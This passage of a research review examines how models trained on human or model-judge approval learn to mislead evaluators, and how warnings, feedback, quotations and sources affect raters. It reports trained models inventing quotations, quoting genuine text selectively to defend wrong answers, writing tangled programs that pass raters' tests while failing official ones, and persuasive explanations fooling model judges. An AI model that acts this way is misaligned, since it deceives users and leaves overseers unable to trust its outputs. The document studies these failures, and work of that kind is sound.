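The model invented evidence both before and after training. Raters often found the earlier inventions nonsensical or irrelevant, but the later ones were more convincing. One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with a made-up quotation that named researchers and cited gains of billions of dollars a year. The rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

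Other arguments used real text selectively. In one story, the Belphins, who rule the Earth, are robots. The trained model argued for the wrong option, that they are an alien race, by quoting lines from the story, including one in which the Belphins claim to rule by the power of love. The rater decided that the argument contained the evidence it needed. A tool for verifying quotations wouldn't have exposed this error, because the quotations were genuine and the model's inference from them was wrong.

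The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made it easy to see that something was wrong. After training, arguments usually stuck to one answer, and the flaws in their reasoning were harder to spot. The model had learned to supply the detail and consistency that people expect of a true account.

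The trained model's wrong programs passed tests that raters wrote themselves, which were not used in training. In the examples that Wen and colleagues examined, wrong programs from before training usually failed the rater's first test, while those from after training passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One of these later programs passed only 26.8% of the problem's official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but its rater identified it as wrong.

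Raters also liked to scan a program for places where an unusual input might break it. In one problem, the program had to work out whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier model's program checked the banknotes of the two previous customers even when there might not have been two, and the rater noticed. The trained model's program had no such obvious mistake, so the rater wrote five tests, saw the program pass them all and accepted it.

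The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more tangled branches and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that programmers usually divide their code into. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which were the weakest part of their checking. Wen and colleagues chose the examples themselves, but they also measured a larger set of wrong programs and found the same loss of structure.

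Earlier researchers had built an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it almost perfectly recognized flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues adapted the detector and tried many settings, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. Developers who hope to use such a detector to alert raters would therefore need to test it on errors that no one deliberately trained the model to make.

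A warning might have reduced the raters' mistakes. In the confession study, the warning prevented more mistakes than it caused once more than about 28% of answers were wrong. Here, about half of the reading answers and about two-thirds of the programs were wrong, so a warning would have helped overall if it had affected these raters in a similar way. But making raters more suspicious would not in itself give them a new way to find the fault in a program that passes every test they can think of.

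### What the training left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of the reading result to two features of the training code. When they repeated the training with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original experiment. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen's team had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which the team hadn't known.

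This led them to check what text the models had received during training. To save space, the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, so its limit explains only part of the cut. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question. It judged the shortened passage insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it chose the right answer from the full passages more than 90% of the time.

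The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage. Wen and colleagues list these inputs, without a passage, in an appendix table, but they don't discuss the omission in the main text, where they describe the training as standard RLHF.

In most cases, then, the policy couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model could never check an answer against the text. The most useful thing the policy could still learn was how to argue for a guess. Chandna and colleagues think this makes the experiment more like studies in which researchers deliberately set up training to produce deception. Wen and colleagues had specifically contrasted their own work with those studies.

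A theoretical paper, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), offers a way to describe what happens when a reward omits something important. It splits the true reward into two parts:

true reward = training reward + missing reward

The paper proves that a policy can be perfect by the training reward and still fall short on the true one. This can happen when some action is among the best available under the training reward and would also earn more of the missing reward than the policy currently does. In the reading task, the missing part was agreement with the passage. If a right and a wrong answer came with equally persuasive arguments, the reward model had no sound basis for scoring one above the other.

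The paper also proves that when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make one of them strictly better. That may be why the models settled on a single letter. With the truth hidden, A and B were nearly tied, so a slight quirk in the reward model or a tendency of the starting model could have determined which letter they chose. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

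Correctness improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded it directly, so the shortened passages can't have prevented all learning. This suggests that using a reward model that wasn't given the passage caused at least part of the damage. It doesn't show how much, since some answers may be easier to guess than others without the text.

The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. A policy under that limit might learn to write dense, unreadable code to fit. However, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The main flaw in that task's reward, which Wen and colleagues had disclosed, was that it checked only the two easiest tests.

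### What happened when the text was restored

Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model with the general reward and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. Llama 2 couldn't take in passages that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model with about 8 billion parameters. They also rewrote the prompts, which now required the policy to reason before answering instead of justifying its answer afterwards, and described a system for marking quotations as verified.

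They ran the new model and prompts again without the text, as in the original, to separate the effect of the text from that of the other changes.

| Passages | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened for the policy, absent for the reward model | Original | About 50% | Yes |
| Shortened for the policy, absent for the reward model | New | Close to chance | No |
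| Complete for both | New | About 70% | No |

The write-up gives two different sets of figures for the rise in accuracy with the full text, from 49% to 72% and from 36% to 70%. Either way, training now made the model much better at the task, as RLHF is supposed to.

The comparison between the last two rows is the best evidence of what the passages contributed, because the model and prompts were the same. It is also a rare case of researchers giving an evaluator better evidence and then training a model against it. But the policy received the full passages too, which gave it a better chance of answering correctly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the passages to the reward model. A further run that gave the full passages only to the policy would help separate the two effects.

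Chandna and colleagues write at one point that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text. But the second row shows that the hacking had already disappeared when they changed the model and prompts, even though the text was still missing. They didn't test which of those two changes was responsible. They argue that the original result is fragile in either case, because it depended on one older model or on the wording of the prompts. That criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the missing text caused the hacking.

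Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires accuracy to fall, which leaves out some of what Wen and colleagues measured. In the original run, accuracy fell by only about two points, while wrong answers became much more convincing. A policy could learn to mislead people even if its accuracy stays flat or improves, as long as its remaining errors get harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues ran no new study with human raters, so the false acceptance rate for the retrained models is unknown.

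Better accuracy could still outweigh more convincing errors. Suppose people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before the repaired training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers in every 100 would fall from 51 to 28, and the number that people accepted would fall from about 24 to about 20.

The re-examination has other limits. Of the three runs, it repaired only the one with the general reward. The task-specific reward model should have the same weakness, because it lacked the passages both when it was trained on human verdicts and when it scored the policy, but Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain it. Each run with full passages took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget. The researchers also didn't repeat the programming training.

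### The original team's reply

The first version of the re-examination, posted in December 2025, included a response from Wen's team, who argued that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They said the experiment was a "model organism", which in this field means a model that researchers build with a problem in order to study it. The team had wanted to know what happens when supervision is flawed, which required a flawed reward.

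On this view, the deception was still unintended, because the team never told the model to deceive, showed it examples of deception or directly rewarded it for misleading people. According to the reply, reward models fitted to human preferences also have exploitable flaws, and few people would say that everyone who uses one is deliberately producing misbehaviour. The reply's other point was that intention is a matter of degree.

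The team also argued that the setup was realistic. Popular reinforcement learning software often shortens long inputs, and many smaller AI companies can't afford to train on full texts, though the largest may be able to. The team left the passage out of the reward model's input because real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long document.

This last argument is partly convincing. At 250 words a minute, a rater could read about 750 words in the three minutes allowed, or a fifth of an average passage. But raters can search for the relevant paragraph, which a reward model can't do without the passage. The task-specific reward model also learned from the verdicts of people who had no time limit. They hadn't read the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues note that they had other help, including a tool that checked quotations and, in some cases, opposing arguments.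 The reward model had to imitate their verdicts without that help.

The claim about intention is harder to dispute, but it doesn't settle how far the results generalize, because a team can produce misleading outputs unintentionally and still do so under unusual conditions. Wen and colleagues had presented the work as a study of "standard, innocuous practices", and readers who took that literally would have expected the reward model to at least have access to the text. Calling the experiment a model organism makes its design easier to defend but narrows what the results can show about RLHF in general.

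### What the dispute leaves standing

The re-examination doesn't affect the human verdicts, because people misjudged the trained model's arguments regardless of how it came to write them. Experienced raters with money at stake and the passage in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, on questions where they had accepted fewer than half of the earlier model's. Similar raters working under similar time limits are likely to misjudge outputs of this kind too.

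The programming result is also fairly good evidence that a policy can learn to beat checks that weren't used in its training. The policy was trained on two easy tests and then passed different tests that people made up on the spot, probably because people's tests resemble each other. The reward was deliberately crude, though, and a developer who ran all the available tests would have given the policy much less to exploit.

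This experiment now gives much less support to the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people. It still supports the weaker claim that a policy tends to become more persuasive without becoming more correct when its evaluator can't check the facts and the policy itself often can't find them. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems optimized for users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from hired raters. Fluri later co-wrote *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues more broadly that many studies of humanlike misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before people base important safety decisions on them.

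Separate evidence supports the weaker claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on a set of marketplace scenarios. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The study measured how the model wrote and how satisfied its evaluators were, but not how often anyone accepted a wrong answer, so its results can't replace the false acceptance rates from Wen and colleagues.

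## Telling people and model judges to be careful

In the lie-detection experiments, warnings mostly made people disbelieve more of what they heard, whether or not it was true. AI answers may be different, because they often contain facts the reader knows or contradictions the reader could notice, and a warning might prompt people to look for them. In one experiment, a simple label helped people tell true AI answers from false ones, but the rest of the evidence on general warnings is weaker. Instructions to be careful also affect language models acting as judges, but they seem to change how readily the models accept answers more than how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

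### A warning label on AI answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a label modelled on the one ChatGPT then displayed: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." For each of 54 general questions, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct answer, one with a subtle invention and one with an obvious invention. For one question, the correct answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version made it a pale violet, and the obvious version made it neon green and added that space agencies were keeping this secret.

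Each of 419 people read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half the participants saw the label with every answer.

| Type of answer | Average rating without label | Average rating with label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

With the label, people rated false answers lower and correct answers the same, so they got better at telling the two apart rather than just stricter overall. Unlike the warning in the confession study, the label did no measurable harm to judgments of correct answers, so it would help whatever share of the answers was false.

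The improvement was small. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a correct rejection, people who saw the label rejected 32% of the subtle inventions and 57% of the obvious ones, compared with 25% and 48% for people who didn't see it. Everyone in the experiment was rating accuracy, so even the people without the label had a reason to look for errors. Nahar and colleagues point out that their participants were fairly well educated and used to technology, and that a warning can't help people who don't know enough to recognize a mistake. GPT-3.5 made up the false answers on request, so they may have been easier to spot than the errors of a model trained for approval, like the one that misled the raters in Wen and colleagues' study.

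Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. The label raised dislikes from about 27% of answers to 31%, with the increase coming from the false answers, but had no significant effect on likes or shares. Dislikes from people who had seen the label would therefore be a slightly better signal for training a model, but likes alone would be no better than before. People with the label still missed most of the subtle inventions, so a model trained on their reactions could get better reactions by replacing obvious inventions with subtle ones. Nahar and colleagues didn't train a model to test these predictions.

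### When doubt doesn't lead to rejection

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews evidence on how people use AI systems that speak for an organization, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. It distinguishes three things a warning might change: scepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can doubt an answer without checking it, check it without finding the error, or reject it without checking.

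The review covers 18 studies, few of which used real organizations' systems. Nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, didn't bother to check, or checked and missed the mistake.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a randomized trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to how often they took its advice. In a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues, a message that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. Neither warning seems to have made people better at telling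 right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers have described the results of another disclaimer experiment in conflicting ways. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave people AI advice on logic questions and numerical estimates, and one version of the advice always ended with a reminder to "verify this information". Blanchard and colleagues report that the reminder and two other measures reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some settings, but generally didn't improve "appropriate reliance", which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They add that some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the advice or wrongly rejecting it. But Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite the same experiment as evidence that persistent disclaimers tend to improve appropriate reliance.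 The experiment is therefore poor support for a firm claim in either direction.

General suspicion can lead to worse decisions when the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions using advice that was correct 75% of the time and was presented in different ways. They wrongly overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and rightly overrode wrong advice in 9.7%. With one presentation, participants followed 68% of the correct advice and 56% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77% and 65%. Both groups were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice (a d′ of about 0.3 and 0.4), so the main difference was how much they trusted it. The more trusting group rightly followed or overrode the advice in about 67% of trials, compared with 62% for the other group, because most of the advice was correct. This experiment didn't test a warning, but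 a warning that only made people override more often would have had the same drawback.

More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. The descriptions helped them find errors in three kinds of task. This resembles the earlier experiment in which people who learned of a speaker's motive to lie became more critical of poor statements but hardly changed their view of a good one. However, a developer has to know the model's weaknesses to write such descriptions, and training can change those weaknesses.

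*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tests another kind of specific information. Participants read a briefing before rating 20 claims, 13 of them false. Some learned to recognize misleading strategies and practised on three claims with feedback. The researchers chose in advance to measure the difference between people's average ratings of true and false claims. This was a good choice because most of the claims were false, so people who merely became more cynical would have made fewer mistakes. The researchers concluded that judgement improved without an increase in cynicism. Because some participants also had practice, the result reflects more than the effect of a warning.

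People can also be warned that an AI system may try to change their minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking with a model that tried to shift their political views or beliefs. In one study, another group also learned the model's motives. The experiments measured how far people's attitudes moved, not whether they accepted false claims. Less persuasion is not by itself evidence that people got better at telling good arguments from bad ones, because people who resisted both equally would also look protected.

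### What people learn from an adviser's mistakes

If general warnings often fail, seeing an AI system make mistakes might be more convincing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, and allowed to make false claims. AI researchers call this arrangement consultancy.

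The adviser built a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations without learning the answers. The adviser's track record then made no difference, and the three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them.

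Both experiments ended with a question that the participant had been unsure about, and the adviser was right in about half of these cases. The third experiment was a harder test. It ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Every switch was therefore a false acceptance. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have conversations or just see the adviser's recommendation. The students who had conversations gave up their correct answers this often:

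| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the gap between the two advisers could easily be chance. With feedback, people clearly learned which adviser to trust.

But feedback didn't make people better at recognizing a wrong answer. It reduced false acceptance when the adviser had a bad record and increased it when the adviser had a good one. The simple average of the two groups' false acceptance rates was 44% with feedback and 43% without. People with feedback judged the adviser more than the argument, so two-thirds of them accepted a trusted adviser's first mistake, even though they had been almost certain of the right answer.

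In the first experiment, advisers persuaded people about as often when arguing for wrong answers (82%) as for right ones (76%). Across all four experiments, people resisted false claims better than true ones if they were initially confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave language models an advantage of about 1 percentage point with participants who had been 50% confident, and 17 points with those who had been 90% confident. This supports the idea that a warning mainly helps people who already know enough to use it. But confidence was an unreliable guide, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

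These experiments tested the effect of experiencing an adviser's errors, not the effect of a warning. The instructions in the first experiment warned participants that "the advisor may not always be correct" and told them to think critically, and the second experiment used the same procedure. Neither experiment had a group that hadn't read the warning, so the researchers couldn't measure its effect, but nearly nine in ten people in the second experiment switched despite it.

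People's opinions of the adviser also changed more than their behaviour. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just accepted its answer. In the second, participants noticed even without feedback that the adviser with a perfect record made fewer mistakes, but they were no more likely to follow it than the other advisers. As in the warning studies, people could be sceptical of an AI system and still accept what it told them. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not.

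The participants were mostly students and had no money at stake, and the researchers had told the advisers to mislead them when necessary. Paid raters who are looking for mistakes may be less trusting. But Wen and colleagues found that experienced, paid raters also accepted many wrong answers from a model that argued for them.

### Why raters seldom get this kind of feedback

Jones and colleagues note that people usually ask an AI system about things they don't know, so they can't easily tell when it is wrong. The consequences of bad advice may appear much later or have several possible causes, and some questions never get a definite answer. It is also hard to give raters feedback, because a developer that could tell them straight away whether each verdict was right could often use that information as the reward and wouldn't need the raters.

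A developer can still include some questions with known answers, as Scale AI and OpenAI did for the summarization projects. This may teach raters how reliable the model has been on those questions, but the model keeps changing during training. The third experiment suggests that if the model becomes right more often, feedback could make raters trust it more and so be more likely to accept the errors that remain. Trusting a better model more would be reasonable, though, and could reduce mistakes overall.

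Feedback also doesn't necessarily help people tell which of a single model's answers are wrong. Marusich and colleagues gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. The model was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, and participants learned the correct answer after each of 20 trials. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Even with this feedback, people who saw explanations followed the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw only the prediction.

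*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, although they relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation was inconsistent. In both experiments, explanations mostly made people more accepting, the opposite of a warning's effect.

### Model judges and plausible explanations

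Explanations affect many model judges in the same way. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models that can take in images. Each model judged, without an answer key, whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct. The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, about medical images, charts and pictures that models tend to describe wrongly. For each answer, the researchers varied only the explanation that came with it.

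The judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers with no explanation and 29.7% with a plain one, so false acceptance rose from about 58% to 70%. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so that figure alone would have hidden most of the change. The judges' criterion shifted clearly towards acceptance, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't clearly change on average.

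Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, and found that they had no greater effect on the judges than a plain explanation. Three models, two of which were also judges, rated how persuasive the language was, and the ratings had no relationship with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. Telling a judge to watch for persuasive language may therefore make it look for the wrong thing. Generic text with no specific support for the answer didn't increase acceptance, so the judges seem to have responded to reasons that fitted the answer, even when the image contradicted those reasons.

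Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but explanations led it to accept more wrong answers on a separate set of images.

### Asking a model judge to be conservative or to answer first

Cai and colleagues tested five prompt changes on ten of the judges, using the persuasive explanations. The two most effective were telling the judge to be conservative, which increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, and telling it to answer the question itself before judging the proposed answer, which increased rejection by 13% on average. These seem to be relative increases, since a judge that the researchers single out for its large improvement gained only 22.7 percentage points.

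The effect on right answers is harder to interpret. Acceptance of right answers rose by 11% with the conservative instruction and 12% with answering first. But Cai and colleagues measured these increases against judging without an explanation, whereas they measured the improvements on wrong answers against judging with one. Explanations alone already increased acceptance of right answers, so these increases don't show that the instructions helped.

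A rough calculation puts the results on the same scale by applying the relative changes to the averages for all 14 judges. The averages for the ten judges that received the instructions may differ.

| What the judge receives | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Answer and persuasive explanation | 30% | 13% | 0.62 |
| The same, with conservative instruction | about 37% | about 15% | 0.72 |
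| The same, answering first | about 34% | about 14% | 0.66 |

The conservative instruction recovered a little over half of the lost rejections, and answering first recovered about a third. Both also seem to have caused a few more false rejections than explanations alone. With the conservative instruction, the judges rejected 15% of right answers. They would have rejected about 17% if the instruction had only made them stricter, with no change in d′. The estimates are too rough for that difference to show better discrimination. The clearest effect was on response bias, which fits the earlier study of 13 models, where the type of standing instruction affected the criterion more than discrimination.

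The averages also hide large differences between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points, to above its rate without explanations. InternVL3.5-8B had rejected 42% of wrong answers without an explanation but only 13% with a persuasive one, and the instruction lowered that rate by one more point. A developer would have to test the instruction on the judge it planned to use, with both right and wrong answers.

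A judge that answers the question first can compare its own answer with the proposed one. This should help more than being stricter, but only if the judge's own answer is usually right. On the main questions, the 14 judges got only 52% right on average when they answered for themselves. So a judge that answers first will often compare a right answer with its own wrong one, or make the same mistake as the answer it is judging.

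Being able to answer a question correctly doesn't fully protect a judge from persuasive explanations either. On a separate set of 70 easier questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of these questions correctly, but its rejection rate for wrong answers still fell by 7.2 percentage points when they came with an explanation.

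All these tests used fixed answers, and Cai and colleagues didn't train a model against the instructed judges. On the main questions, judges with the conservative instruction would still accept roughly 63% of the wrong answers. If a model were trained against them, each acceptance would reward it for both the wrong answer and the explanation that made it plausible.

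## Giving raters quotations and sources to check

Quotations and sources let raters check whether evidence supports an AI model's answer. With only a warning, raters still have to rely on what they already know or on how the answer sounds. People seem to judge AI outputs better with quotations and sources than with an AI system's explanations or verdicts. But a wrong answer can come with a genuine quotation, and a model trained for approval could learn to produce more such answers.

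### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, described GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's language model Gopher that gives a quotation with every answer. It works in three steps:

1. The system sends the question to Google Search and gives Gopher text from the pages it finds.
2. Gopher writes an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. The software can restrict the quotation to exact text from the page, so that Gopher can't make one up.
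3. Gopher repeats this up to 64 times, a reward model scores the results, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

The reward model learned from about 33,000 pairs of answers that paid raters had compared. The raters also judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. A plausible answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question. A supported answer came with a quotation that was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters were supposed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or if they needed more information. One answer explained that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does. A web page supported this claim, but the explanation wasn't plausible.

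The software therefore checked that the quotation was real, and people checked that it supported the answer. This saved raters from reading whole web pages, but they had to judge the quotation without the text around it. The reward model didn't receive the rest of the page either, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as the people using the system.

Raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence that people had selected. For 121 questions that called for a longer explanation, the figure was 67%. When the system wrote only one answer per question, reinforcement learning raised approval from 50% to 61% on the factual questions and from 36% to 46% on the others. The system could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. When it attempted only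 70% of the questions, approval rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the others.

### Supported but false

These figures measure raters' approval, not whether the answers are true. To compare the two, Menick and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. In one evaluation, raters judged GopherCite's answers with their quotations, as usual. In another, raters judged the same answers without the quotations, against TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

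Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were truthful. Even if they approved every truthful answer, they also approved untruthful answers equal to 36.9% of the total. Untruthful answers made up 77.6% of the total, so the raters' false acceptance rate was at least about 48%. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

The quotations also didn't make the answers more truthful. The original Gopher, which answered without quotations, was truthful 31.0% of the time, partly because it gave answers that said little more often than GopherCite did. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was almost the same for Gopher (21.2%) and GopherCite (22.2%).

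When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as plausible and supported. Their comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true, so some of these false acceptances came from how they understood "supported" rather than from being fooled.

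Requiring a quotation can also put true answers at a disadvantage. There may be no web page saying that Red Bull can't make anyone grow wings, so a model that answers truthfully has nothing to quote. Menick and colleagues give another example, the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A single short quotation can't establish this, because the evidence would be a list of every president's occupations. If raters reject such answers for lack of support, training will favour false answers that come with a quotation.

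A quotation can mislead in less obvious ways too. The quoted page may be unreliable, or a model may quote one study and leave out several that failed to repeat its result. The model may also quote one side of a dispute as if the matter were settled. Raters who see only the quotation can't easily detect any of this.

The TruthfulQA test used a version of GopherCite that was trained on approved examples, without reinforcement learning, and gave whichever of 16 candidate answers a reward model scored highest. The test shows that the rate at which answers are approved and the rate at which they are true can differ widely, but not whether further training widens the gap.

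### What a verified quotation leaves open

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the raters had even less access to the source. Language models argued about the answers to questions on science-fiction stories the raters couldn't read. The models could quote from the story, and a tool marked a quotation as verified if it exactly matched part of the text. The researchers told the raters to trust only verified quotations.

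The tool confirms only that the quoted words appear in the story. The character who speaks them may be dishonest, the next sentence may contradict them, another passage may matter more, or the answer may not follow from them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a rater accepted a wrong answer whose quotations were genuine but didn't support it.

In a test with GPT-4-Turbo as both the arguing model and the judge, the judge was most accurate when it received only quotations and least accurate when it received only arguments. Arguments gave a model defending the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead the judge than quotations did. But some model judges believed unverified quotations despite being instructed not to.

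The tool's weakness was clearest in consultancy, where the judge hears from only one model. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of these mistakes and found that in 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. The consultant had often quoted lines that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would disprove it. A judge who finds no contrary evidence can't know whether none exists or the consultant has left it out. Only 14% of the mistakes came from judges going along with a consultant that offered no plausible evidence.

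Khan and colleagues also had consultants write several arguments and used another model to pick the most persuasive. The model judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive, even though the tool still checked every quotation. The researchers selected among finished arguments rather than training the consultants, but reinforcement learning would push in the same direction if the judge's approval were the reward.

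### A wrong answer with an accurate quotation

Suppose someone asks two models whether a new drug reduced headaches over a six-month trial. The trial report, invented for this example, includes this passage: "In the first month, patients who took the drug reported fewer headaches than those who took a placebo. By the sixth month, there was no difference between the groups."

The first model wrongly answers "Yes, it clearly did" and accurately quotes "patients who took the drug reported fewer headaches than those who took a placebo". The second correctly answers "I don't think so, the benefit may have worn off" and quotes the other sentence, but writes "differences" instead of "difference".

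| How the rater judges | Confident wrong answer | Hesitant right answer |
|---|---|---|
| By tone | Probably accepts | Probably rejects |
| By whether the quotation matches exactly | Accepts | Rejects |
| By reading the surrounding passage | Rejects | Accepts |

Judging by tone is cue-based, because a model can sound confident whether or not it is right. Matching the quotation is a real check, but it shows only that the words were copied correctly, and here it leads to the same two mistakes. Only the rater who reads past the quotation learns that the benefit had disappeared by the sixth month, and even that rater would be misled if the report itself was wrong.

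A rater who gives credit for a citation without opening it is still judging the answer by its appearance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists citations, structured answers and a confident tone among the features that make a language model seem like an expert. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that any model asked to support a claim can produce a well-formed reference, whether or not the source exists. Raters have to look outside the answer to find out, and these checks are sometimes wrong.

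### Evidence compared with verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared several kinds of help for people checking facts. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. An AI assistant had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. The researchers could show raters all of this or only parts.

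The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdicts were right on only 60.5% of these, so raters had good reason not to accept them without checking. The study assigned a separate group, averaging 72 people, to each of ten conditions, three of which appear here.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong | Overall accuracy |
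|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. Raters who saw the verdicts and reasoning did very well when the assistant was right and badly when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Those who saw only the search results and quotations improved when the assistant was right and did no worse when it was wrong. This was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy compared with no assistance. However, these raters' advantage over the group that also saw reasoning and verdicts wasn't statistically significant.

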